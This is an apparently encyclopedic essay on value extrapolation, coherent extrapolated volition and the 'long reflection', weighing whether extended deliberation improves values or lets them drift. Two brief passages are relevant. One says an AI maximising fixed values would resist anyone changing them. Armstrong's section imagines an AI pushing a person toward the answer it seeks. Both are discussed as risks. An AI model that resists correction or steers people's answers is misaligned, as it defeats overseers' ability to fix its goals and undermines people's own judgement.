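# Extended reflection in value extrapolation: how long deliberation helps and when it becomes dangerous

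## What value extrapolation is and why the length of reflection matters

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, so that somebody can act on that rather than on the opinions they hold today. Most of the writing on it comes from research on artificial intelligence, where people worry that a very powerful system would pursue whatever goals its builders gave it, including mistaken ones. Philosophers have also applied the idea to humanity as a whole, which may one day have to decide what to do with the resources of other star systems. Both uses require a reflection process, which covers who deliberates, what information they get, what rules they follow and how long they continue. Whether it is wise to allow plenty of time depends on how the extra time affects the people deliberating.

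### From a wrong guess to a wrong wish

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his "decision", and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along, because it held the diamond. To find Fred's volition, the friend imagines what Fred would choose if the only difference were that he knew where the diamond was. This imagined Fred is so close to the real one that people do this constantly without noticing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia article on the same proposal, gives a similar example in which somebody asks for orange juice, the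 refrigerator holds only lemonade, and the helper brings lemonade.

Correcting a value takes more work. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, and says he must because Steve hurts people. An observer who could see inside Fred's mind finds that Fred hates Steve and invented this reason to justify himself. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The observer then works out how Fred would develop. Fred learns that the beings of pure energy are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred still deepens. As his hatred fades, he no longer wants Steve dead, and his earlier plan horrifies him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

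Anyone can check box B by opening it, but no similar check can settle the question about Steve. The evidence there is two conflicting attitudes in Fred, his hatred and his scruple, and a forecast of which would win if he kept growing. That forecast covers years and has to assume they go well, because if Fred spent them brooding, he might keep the hatred and lose the scruple.

In an even harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. He would need years of schooling, would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and might have to become smarter. Yudkowsky grants that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them as himself.

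### The formula and its clauses

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal, built on these stories, that an extremely capable AI should act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they agree. He defines CEV as what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

The example of Fred and the boxes illustrates "knew more." For "thought faster," the example is a man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see, and prefer, a way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky uses "faster" loosely to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons. The clause "were more the people we wished we were" saves Steve, because people have desires they would rather be without, and the extrapolation gives weight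 to their wish to be better.

Yudkowsky includes the fourth clause because he does not want to extrapolate the person somebody would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. People predictably live among other people, so a solitary extrapolation would be a bad forecast. He also thinks that company is part of what makes people kinder, and he wants the extrapolation to include what he calls "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness" ("memetic" refers to how ideas pass from one mind to the next). He allows that the extrapolated people, who are themselves open to influence, may judge some of these forces not worth including, and gives the most appealing trash-talk television show as an example.

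The rest of the formula limits what the AI may do with the result. It should act where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes reinforce each other, and leave options open elsewhere. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a slight, confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also has rough measures of how scattered, how self-contradictory and how remote from present-day people an extrapolated wish is, which bear on when to stop. Under the last two clauses, people's wishes about how the extrapolation is done also count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if that is what they would want. Yudkowsky thought of CEV as a starting point for asking what arrangement humanity wants, and Arbital adds that nobody should try it with the first powerful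 AI they build, because it is too complicated to get right on a first attempt.

The formula does not specify a number of years. Yudkowsky comes closest to giving one in an answer to a reader, where he illustrates the ideal that the AI should approximate: put new knowledge into a person's mind, have them sit and think for a year, see what their opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. Including the week spent on the banana, these periods span a factor of more than 1,000, and the same reasons for trusting the result are unlikely to hold across the whole range.

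### Two wider ideas: indirect normativity and the long reflection

CEV is one case of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure that determines its values instead of a list of values. According to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, the procedure typically refers to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *Superintelligence 14*, a set of notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), says the attraction is that the AI does the hard intellectual work. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expresses the idea as a formula. If U(w) is how good he would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection, the AI should take the action a that maximises the expected value of U(w) given a. The AI does not have to know U, since it can act sensibly on its uncertainty about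 what he would conclude. But possible worlds are enormous, and Christiano warns that to evaluate one properly people might have to think so long that they "become very different people than we are today". He therefore suggests that the imagined reflection should judge actions, which are more familiar, and he sets a much higher standard for any process that would be given control of the entire future.

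The long reflection is a proposed period of history, defined without reference to AI, in which a humanity safe from extinction works out its values before taking irreversible steps. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill described a world where the risk of extinction is close to zero, technology is far beyond today's, and perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value before anyone starts settling the stars. *What is existential security* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's version, which has three phases: humanity first makes itself safe, then reflects, then goes on to achieve its potential. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of the duration that range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years, a figure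 that also comes from MacAskill. It also records the objection that making humanity so safe would almost certainly require some of the large irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to precede.

### Who does the reflecting

Jordan Arel's essay *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* (2025) lists CEV and the long reflection as candidates for the same role. The two differ considerably in who has to do the deliberating.

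The long reflection is actual reflection. People age, argue, raise children and change their minds while the world changes around them. If their values shift, the people in charge afterwards are the ones who lived through the shift. CEV relies on hypothetical reflection, in which an AI predicts or simulates what people would conclude while the people themselves stay as they are. Fred never hears the arguments that changed the extrapolated Fred's mind. Given enough computing power, the AI might extrapolate fifty years of Fred growing up in an afternoon, and Fred would then live with the conclusions of a version of himself he never became.

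Arbital rejects the suggestion that an AI should extrapolate values by simply predicting what civilisation will think in a thousand years, for two reasons. The AI would itself affect what people come to think. And if it held back, people might by then have modified their own brains and accidentally left themselves in a state of bliss, in which case even an accurate forecast would be useless. So hypothetical reflection has to follow a chosen path, on which values change only in approved ways, such as through learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better. Someone has to approve these changes, and a fifty-year path would involve a great many of them.

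Hypothetical and actual reflection can also overlap. Readers often asked Yudkowsky what happens if an AI cannot model people without simulating them in such detail that the simulation is itself a person. He replied that perfect prediction of individuals is impossible anyway and that CEV may not need it. An AI might be able to predict with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree to some proposition, without knowing how any particular person would decide. He conceded, though, that a ban on sentient simulations could limit accuracy and might bias the results. If designers do use simulations that detailed, reflection that is hypothetical for Fred is actual for his simulated copy, who experiences whatever effects fifty years of deliberation would have on a mind. The word "deliberator" covers both people and simulated copies of people who take part in reflection.

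### A session, a lifetime, a civilisation

Talk of "longer reflection" runs together at least three lengths of time.

A session of reflection lasts from minutes to perhaps a few weeks. Examples are the banana case and someone giving up a feud after an evening of argument. Afterwards, they are plainly still the same person, remember what they used to think, and can usually say which fact or argument changed their mind.

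A simulated lifetime runs from about a year to many decades, or longer if the deliberator does not age. Yudkowsky's year of thinking and fifty years of growing up both fall in this range. Deliberators have time to change their character and their standards for a good argument, as well as their opinions. Ordinary lives offer some guide to these changes, although nobody has spent one doing little else but working out their values.

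Reflection by a civilisation over centuries is different again, because the people who start it will not finish it unless lives become much longer. Values then pass through teaching, institutions and fashion, and most participants inherit the debate partway through. It is not obvious what it would mean for the founders to endorse an outcome reached 9,900 years after their deaths.

### Why more time might help, and why it might not

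Longer reflection seems like a safeguard because people eventually notice their errors. Wiblin and Harris bring up Immanuel Kant, an early supporter of universal democracy who also ranked the races by moral worth and thought women had no place in civil society. An Arbital thought experiment describes ancient Greeks who program a superintelligence to seek glorious deaths in battle. Neither Kant nor the Greeks would have caught their mistakes with only a little more reflection. MacAskill argues in the Wiblin and Harris interview that a false moral belief produces no failed experiment, so only further moral reflection can reveal it. If he is right, cutting reflection short leaves errors in place that nothing else will remove.

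When reflection goes wrong, no failed experiment reveals the error. Longer reflection also gives more room for value drift, which is change in values that the person would not have endorsed at the start, and each step may look reasonable from the one before. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous for this reason. If moral progress is a random walk and the present happens to be a lucky point on it, another thousand years could lead back towards the average. MacAskill answered that moral progress is not in general a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. His answer addresses the randomness, but those forces could push beliefs in a bad direction as steadily as in a good one.

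Yudkowsky doubts that people at the start of a long reflection could look at the result and tell whether they had learned or drifted. He suggests that if Americans of 1800 saw the United States of 2000, the abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and perhaps wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people now, so their horror would not prove that the reflection had gone wrong. Their approval after reflecting would also be weak evidence that it had gone well, because people whose values have changed will mostly be pleased with their new values.

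There are three broad views on how long people should reflect. The first is that they should take as long as they need, because almost any delay is better than a permanent mistake. The second is that reflection can itself lead values astray, and longer reflection gives it more chances to do so. The third is that people should deliberate in stages of limited length, checking the result of each before starting the next, and use resets, which return the deliberators to an earlier state of mind and pass on only a limited record of what they found.

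## The case for reflecting as long as it takes

William MacAskill and Toby Ord are the main defenders of the view that humanity should take as long as it needs to reflect on its values. Ord set it out in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival. Yudkowsky never called for a long reflection, but he insisted for similar reasons that an AI's goals must allow for moral growth. The argument is that people in the past did terrible things that seemed normal to them, so people today are probably doing some too. A few thousand years of unsystematic argument corrected many of the old errors. Humanity should therefore remove whatever could cut that process short, let it continue, and put off anything it could not undo.

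### Errors that looked normal

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over a few thousand years, and that it still chilled him how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus. He wondered whether his own generation would soon look like barbarians. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless, so how normal a practice seems now is weak evidence that it is acceptable. His candidates for what later generations might condemn include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school, buying mass-manufactured tools and living without "sandestins", magical servants from Jack Vance's fantasy novels. The sillier items help his point, because a list of practices that readers already doubted would leave out the errors nobody suspects.

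He concludes that an extrapolation of people's values has to run long enough for them to realise, with horror, that something they all do is a crime. This sets a minimum length, though nobody can state it in years. If the extrapolation stops too early, the resulting values still permit the crime, now with the authority of a considered judgement.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse offer factory farming as a more sober candidate in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity is likely to reach a very good future. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, this is a moral catastrophe that most people take part in without much thought. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, so over the last century or so people did a lot to correct old errors but also added at least one very large new one.

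Errors like these matter more once somebody writes values into a powerful AI. Yudkowsky complained that everyone he met had a short list of principles to program in, which he mocked as the "Four Great Moral Principles", and that none of them had asked what would happen if the list was wrong. An AI that maximises a fixed measure of value will resist anyone who tries to change it, because the change would make things worse by the existing measure. Even if the programmers were very wise, humanity might outgrow their moral philosophy in a few million years and be unable to replace it. CEV is meant to avoid this by replacing itself or shutting down if people would want that, and by changing a rule now if they would be horrified by it later.

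### Three thousand years without a plan

Ord bases his optimism on the historical record. Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are too flawed for extra thinking time to be enough. Ord replied in comments in 2026 that a very messy process, running through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, has produced dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years. It did so even though conditions were often terrible, and people able and free to think about such questions were often few and out of touch with one another. He claims that if humanity removes the traps in which it could get stuck and gives the process enough time, "we should get there". Presumably a safe and prosperous world, with billions of educated people in contact with one another, could do better than a few scattered scholars did.

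*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the idea, quotes the passages of Ord's book that describe the goal of the reflection, which is a final answer to what kind of future would be best for humanity. If moral questions have true answers, this is the true answer; if they do not, it is the one people would converge on after ideal reflection. Ord allows that reason may be unable to settle some disputes, in which case he thinks humanity should look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views, perhaps by dividing the galaxies among them. He also wants scientists to use the time to find out what is physically achievable and what people would give up by taking one irreversible path over another.

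Ord is wary of giving the reflection any formal structure. He thinks people could improve somewhat on a free-for-all, but that attempts to formalise the process could make it more likely to get stuck. He does not explain why, but one plausible reason is that formal rules have to fix at the outset who takes part, what counts as a good argument and what settles a question, and a mistake in any of these would affect everything that followed. Philosophers have managed without such rules for three thousand years, and Ord is less worried that a bad start would doom the process if it has no official start.

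Traps are the weak point in this picture. A trap is a value system that people are very likely to adopt once they consider it, and that is much worse than what good reflection would reach. Ord uses the word more loosely, for anything the process could get stuck in. He expects traps to move slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them as they go, and he accepts that "first eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification. Communism fits his expectation fairly well. It took decades to spread and never reached everyone, so outsiders could see how it was turning out. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think there may be ideas so potent that considering one makes a person likely to adopt it and less likely to change their mind again. If such an idea reached everybody within a few years, no outsiders would be left to learn from the mistake.

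An informal process also leaves open who takes part. *Reading List Preview* notes that Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people then alive played no part. It also raises the worry that those who do take part may, after reflecting for a very long time, decide that anyone who still disagrees has not reflected enough, and lose sympathy for them.

### What 10,000 years would cost

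If humanity waits before settling other galaxies, some of them will pass out of reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever get beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts that distance at about 16.5 billion light years, and the sphere inside it contains roughly 20 billion galaxies. The edge of the sphere moves inwards by about one light year a year, measured on a grid that expands along with space.

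The volume of a sphere varies with the cube of its radius, so a very small proportional cut in the radius reduces the volume by about three times that proportion. Here the yearly loss is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. That is about three galaxies a year. Over 10,000 years the loss is one part in 500,000 (0.0002 per cent), or about 30,000 galaxies.

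| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 500 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | 4 in 5 |

Ord argues that the loss should be judged as a proportion, although thirty thousand galaxies is enormous in absolute terms. By his reckoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings an improvement of one part in five billion in either humanity's chance of surviving to set out or the quality of what it does in each galaxy it reaches. A delay of 10,000 years requires an improvement of one part in 500,000. The table also shows why Ord treats thousands of years as ideal and millions as the upper limit before the loss becomes appreciable.

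MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. If 10,000 years of reflection raised that from 5 per cent to 6, the future would be worth a fifth more, and the gain would be about 100,000 times the loss from the delay. His estimate could be badly wrong and the gain would still be larger than the loss.

Ord also relies on the standard cosmological model, which could be wrong. It assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If that density grew over time, the expansion would eventually tear everything apart, and humanity would have less time to reflect. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies within reach, and the loss from waiting would be smaller than the table shows. The proportional loss is about the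 same for ships travelling at any speed of at least 2 per cent of light speed.

Humanity also has to survive while it reflects. As *What is existential security* notes, even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it continues for long enough. If the chance of extinction were one in a million each year, it would add up to about 1 per cent over 10,000 years, which is 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies over the same period. Some of that risk would exist anyway, so only the risk added by waiting counts against reflection. That added risk could be substantial, because a species that stays in one solar system can lose everything in one disaster. Ord therefore puts safety first, which he compares to putting out the current fires and building good defences against new ones before sitting down to think.

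### Hanson's objection: a world government that never ends

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a crazy bad idea in a 2021 blog post, excerpted in Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021). Hanson argues that many small choices pointing the same way can add up, within a few decades, to social changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require an authority with far more power than it takes to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called a "world government". People who grew up under it would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely. A year earlier, Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) had similarly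 asked why humanity would ever want to stop if it really could spend 10,000 years on a collective philosophy project.

Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. Only radical technologies and choices would wait, such as superintelligent AI, which Ord would put off until after the reflection, and the spread of humanity through the galaxy. People would delay each one until they were sure that its risk was low or unavoidable, or until they had found a safer version. They could then go ahead with the ones they judged worthwhile, without waiting to settle every moral question.

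Ord's version answers the part of the objection about a static world, because people will not get used to stasis if medicine, politics and most technology keep changing. (One commenter on Schubert's post doubts that stasis would feel so strange, since people saw very little change for most of history.) But Hanson began with small, ordinary choices, and Ord's version lets those continue. If they can settle humanity's direction as firmly as a radical technology can, some of the future will be decided before the reflection ends.

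It is also hard to say which changes must wait. Another commenter suggested allowing any change that people could in principle reverse, however difficult. Someone replied in the same thread that, with enough money and coordination, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, so the test rules out very little. Ageing is an awkward case. If researchers could stop it within a century, it is hard to imagine a society that funds research on Alzheimer's disease but for thousands of years forbids any treatment that would let people live past 120. Even Ord's own book includes genetic improvements to human biology among the steps that people should think through first, though many individuals would badly want them for themselves.

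Ord's reply is weakest on the worry about global control. In his book he guesses that humanity could make itself safe with a bare minimum of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But even a short list of forbidden steps has to bind every country and company for thousands of years, because one group with a fleet of starships or a superintelligent AI could end the arrangement for everybody. Even if the debate is as informal as Ord likes, the ban on those steps has to be formal, and somebody has to have the authority to lift it. Hanson's worry about a small group with a veto applies to whoever holds that authority.

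The commenters on Schubert's post also disagreed about how bad an endless reflection would be. One preferred it to a future in which AI destroys humanity or economic pressure reshapes people's values. Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* forecasts a society of emulated human brains, preferred even an unregulated version of that society to an endless reflection.

By Ord's figures, if humanity never set out for other galaxies, only 55 of the original 20 billion would still be within reach after about 150 billion years. A reflection that never ended would therefore lose nearly all of them. If a planned 10,000-year reflection had a one in 500,000 chance of never ending, the expected loss from that risk would be about as large as the loss from the 10,000-year delay itself. Nobody can show that the chance is that small, and it is probably much larger. The small loss from delay therefore matters less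 than it first appears to. The case for a long reflection depends mostly on whether it is more likely to improve humanity's values than to get stuck or go wrong.

### Whether reflective people would agree

When Ord says "we should get there", he assumes that reflection leads somewhere in particular. MacAskill now doubts that it leads most people to the same place. He and Moorhouse think it unlikely that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They regard past moral progress as at best weak evidence that this would happen.

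Part of their reason is that modern people got their values from the same history they are judging, so it is no surprise that they think it went the right way. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead, for example if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Or liberal societies may have spread because they do well in industrial economies, in which case the trend may not continue once AI does the work and human labour has no economic value.

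Another of their reasons bears directly on Ord's argument, because it concerns how the progress happened. Many groups escaped cruelty and subjugation partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do that, and neither can people who do not exist yet. Engineers might one day design digital minds that never complain and that sincerely enjoy a kind of servitude that is still wrong. If most of the remaining errors have victims who cannot or will not object, another few thousand years of the same process may correct fewer of them than the record suggests. This makes the record a less reliable guide to the future, but the point is not decisive, since many of the people who campaigned against slavery had never been slaves, and some people do campaign for chickens.

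Forethought's essay also compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today agree on a good deal, such as the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a cure for malaria. Given unlimited technology and time, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. On this view, longer reflection could make disagreement worse even if nobody makes a mistake.

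MacAskill and Moorhouse see reasons to doubt that reflection would lead people to pursue the same goals, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it are unwilling to act on it. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up agreeing on every detail. These details matter a great deal. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so agreed that only happiness counts, could still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If they did, each might regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

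This undercuts Ord's main aim of reaching a single final answer and puts more weight on his fallback of reconciling the views that remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a very good future is trade between groups with different values. In their example, most people want a future that matches common sense and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it cared about. MacAskill used to estimate the future's expected value at below 1 per cent of what it might be, and he raised this to his present 5 to 10 per cent as he thought through arguments of this kind.

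If trade works, a long reflection may only need to lead a minority to the right view, as long as that minority keeps some bargaining power. This is much easier than convincing everyone, but it depends on power staying widely spread and on preventing threats. For example, someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them to extort resources from people who do care.

Trade also gives people a reason to negotiate early. At present many people would be satisfied with comforts that take few resources on a cosmic scale, so they might readily give up any claim to distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once such people are very rich, their remaining wants will be for things of which more is always better, and a deal will be harder to reach. They think that reflection with the help of advanced AI could also push people towards values that call for as many resources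 as possible. If humanity reflected for 10,000 years before bargaining, people would understand much better what they were bargaining over, but by then they might want too much to reach a deal.

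## The case that more reflection can lead values astray

Ord and MacAskill rely on people eventually noticing their moral mistakes. This works best while someone still holds the old values and can object to the new ones. Several writers have concluded that extra time for reflection is itself a risk, though they disagree about why.

### When the stopping rule decides the answer

Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, asks what makes a process of changing values stop. People who pursue pleasure above all might stop at a drowsy contentment they do not want to wake from. Uploads (human minds running on computers) might, under pressure to be efficient, give up one part of themselves after another until nobody is left to object. An AI that has to find out what a person wants might push them until they give the answer it is seeking. CEV runs until the idealised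 person sees no further need to change.

All these processes stop when some condition is met, such as contentment or an absence of objections. Armstrong calls such conditions "local" because they don't depend on where the process began or how it got there. He argues that a process with a local stopping condition can drift very far, even when the force pushing it is weak.

He illustrates this with a game. Two players each name a number, starting from the top of the permitted range. The player with the higher number will receive that many euros, and the player with the strictly lower number will receive theirs plus two. They take turns changing their numbers until neither wants to.

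Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 100 in multiples of 50 cents, and players can only lower theirs. At the start Ann and Ben would each receive €100. Ann drops to 99.50, which would pay her €101.50. Ben would receive €100 if he stayed at 100, but €101 if he dropped to 99, so he drops. Ann now has the higher number and would receive only €99.50, so she drops to 98.50, which would pay her €100.50. From Ben's first move onwards, every move gains the mover €1 and costs the other player €2. After 200 moves Ben is at 0 and Ann is at 50 cents. She would lose money by joining him at 0, so they stop. Their combined payoff has fallen from €200 to €2.50, although each player gained from every move they made. A wider range would let them lose more, and Armstrong concludes that there is no limit to how bad such a process can get.

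The slide depends on the rule that players can only go down, though Armstrong does not mention this. Without that rule, once one player had reached 98, the other would do better to go back up to 100 and take €100 than to undercut again for €99.50. The numbers would then circle between about 98 and 100. So a local stopping rule leads to disaster only if the players also make moves that they cannot or will not take back. Editing one's own motives can be such a move, because it may leave no motive for undoing the edit, whereas a change of mind after reading a book can often be reversed.

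One commenter doubted that stopping had much to do with the problem, since a future that swung back and forth between drowsy pleasure-seekers and empty uploads would never settle but would be about as bad as either. Armstrong answered that if a destination is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. This test is demanding. The Americans of 1800 in Yudkowsky's example would have judged the United States of 2000 unacceptable, partly for bad reasons.

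### Seven improvements in a row

In an earlier essay, *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong imagines his own extrapolated volition going wrong. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more, so Armstrong 2 cares perfectly about all humans and decides to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to rank humans above animals and values all sentient creatures equally. Armstrong 4 notices that nobody has a clear definition of sentience, so he extends his concern to everything alive. Viruses make the boundary of life look arbitrary too, so Armstrong 5 decides to value all worthwhile things, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 finds beauty in everything and values everything. This leaves Armstrong 7 in turmoil, because animals keep eating one another and destroying valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

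Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen. He doesn't favor Armstrong 7's values just because they developed from his own, since he thinks torture could make him accept any values. An imaginary critic objects that Armstrong would have wanted to take each step. Armstrong thanks the critic for the warning and says he must now change the path he would want to follow, but he isn't sure how, because being more altruistic and learning more both still sound good to him.

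Readers found mistakes in the chain. The lack of a sharp line around sentience does not make a bacterium as sentient as a dog, "Value all worthwhile things" is circular, and if each Armstrong is cleverer than the last, the fifth ought to notice the mistakes. These objections are right about this chain, but they are less reassuring about one whose steps contain subtler mistakes, or none that anyone could point to. Another reader imagined showing the story to a young AI as an example of what CEV should not do. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The reader is not smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and the AI then asks him for a rule about which upgrades are safe. One reply chose the first step as the forbidden one, and another chose the last.

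Values can also erode gradually, without any unusual step. If a person keeps 99 per cent of their concerns at each step of reflection, they have about 37 per cent left after 100 steps (0.99^100) and less than 1 per cent after 500. This calculation assumes that people never recover a concern they have dropped and that every concern is worth keeping. The second assumption does not always hold, since Fred was better off without his hatred of Steve.

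Kaj Sotala, a researcher who writes about AI risk, made a similar point in reply to Armstrong's essay on stopping, arguing that values can end up arbitrarily far from present ones without becoming arbitrarily bad. He imagines a person's values as a position in a space with 100 dimensions, only ten of which the person cares about deeply. The values could drift any distance along the other 90 without the person losing anything that mattered much to them. Sotala values nature, literature, democracy and the human species, but he would not mind if his descendants replaced all of them with something incomprehensible, as long as those descendants were happy and did not suffer much.

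Armstrong's answer was to measure how far values have moved by how much worse the resulting world would be by the original values. Let U and V be two sets of values that each assign scores to possible outcomes. The distance from U to V is U's score for the world a U-maximiser would make, minus U's score for the world a V-maximiser would make. If Sotala's descendants want strange things but make a world that he would rate at 95 out of 100, and his ideal world rates 100, their values are only 5 away from his. Distance and badness are the same thing on this measure, so Sotala's objection no longer applies. But using the measure requires knowing U, and Armstrong himself thinks that "current human values" has no rigorous meaning.

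He also mentions that the measure breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. This explains how his seven selves get so far. Suppose a person passes through three sets of values, and there are three worlds they might make:

| | World X | World Y | World Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self's score | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second self's score | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Third self's score | 0 | 9 | 10 |

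Suppose a person's first self would make world X. If they turn into a second self, they will make Y, which is 1 point worse than X by the first self's standards. If they then turn into a third self, they will make Z, which is 1 point worse than Y by the second self's standards but 10 points worse than X by the first self's. With ordinary distances, two steps of length 1 cannot take anyone more than 2 from where they started. Two small changes in values can lead to a much larger loss, because each change is measured by a different self's standards.

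The first self could avoid this by looking ahead and refusing to change, which is roughly what Armstrong tells his imaginary critic. However, one of his readers thought of a white man in the 18th century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would next lead to rights for women. The man predicts this correctly and is sincerely horrified by it. Another commenter saw the same problem with an AI that rejects any change in a person's values if the person would now dislike where it leads. Such an AI would protect people from ending up like Armstrong 7, but it would also keep a committed racist racist forever.

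### Nothing to check the changes against

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that people have no record of what they really care about. This makes a bad step harder to catch, because they can't check each new self against such a record. He contrasts them with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips!" written into a slot in its design. Its programmers can make Clippy much cleverer and better informed, and as long as they leave the slot alone, they know that its goal is unchanged. Human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, with no such slot. Idealising people is meant to turn that tangle into definite values, so nobody can simply tell its designers to keep the values the same.

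Carlsmith asks what he would make of a version of himself who had full information. Such a being would be nothing like a well-read human, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", who has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines, computing something that ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and tries comparing it to abstract jazz. Ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which he understands and likes, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that ordinary Joe cannot see, or his values may have gone wrong. Ordinary Joe would certainly agree with galaxy Joe after going through the same process, but that doesn't help him decide whether to trust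 it.

He also gives a more ordinary case, in which a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. If she reads it, she will think that it opened her eyes, but at present she thinks it would be closer to brainwashing. She has the same facts before and after, including an accurate forecast of her own conversion, and she cannot tell from them which view to take.

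One possible test treats persuasion as suspect if it would work equally well for any conclusion. A speaker who can convince a crowd of anything gives them no reason to believe him. Carlsmith sees some merit in this test, but people also love their home towns and would have loved other towns if they had grown up there, which doesn't seem to make their love suspect. The novel also passes the test, because it could persuade readers only of egoism.

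Other ways of identifying a trustworthy process also have problems. Giving a person all the facts corrects mistakes about means, such as drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin, but it does not settle conflicts between things they want for their own sake. They could choose the process they now prefer, but their preferences about that may conflict too, and some people would choose a process that locked in their errors early. Asking which process they would choose after going through it is no better, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips might say the brainwashing had shown them the truth.

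This makes it hard to say how much reflection is enough. Carlsmith considers a rule under which his values are whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step for a thousand years. He then wonders why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or more layers of checking. If there were an independent truth, each addition might bring him closer to it. But for someone who thinks the process creates the answer, every stopping point looks arbitrary, and a longer process is just a different one that isn't obviously better.

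Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. He expects the many possible idealised versions of himself to agree about quite a lot, since hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats. He thinks a person can treat these versions as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. He imagines a civilisation of ghostly copies of himself who explore new ways of thinking and report back. At first he is inclined to defer to them, but his confidence fades as they become harder to understand. On this view, longer reflection may well lead to more discoveries, but eventually the people who have to act on those discoveries will be unable to recognise them.

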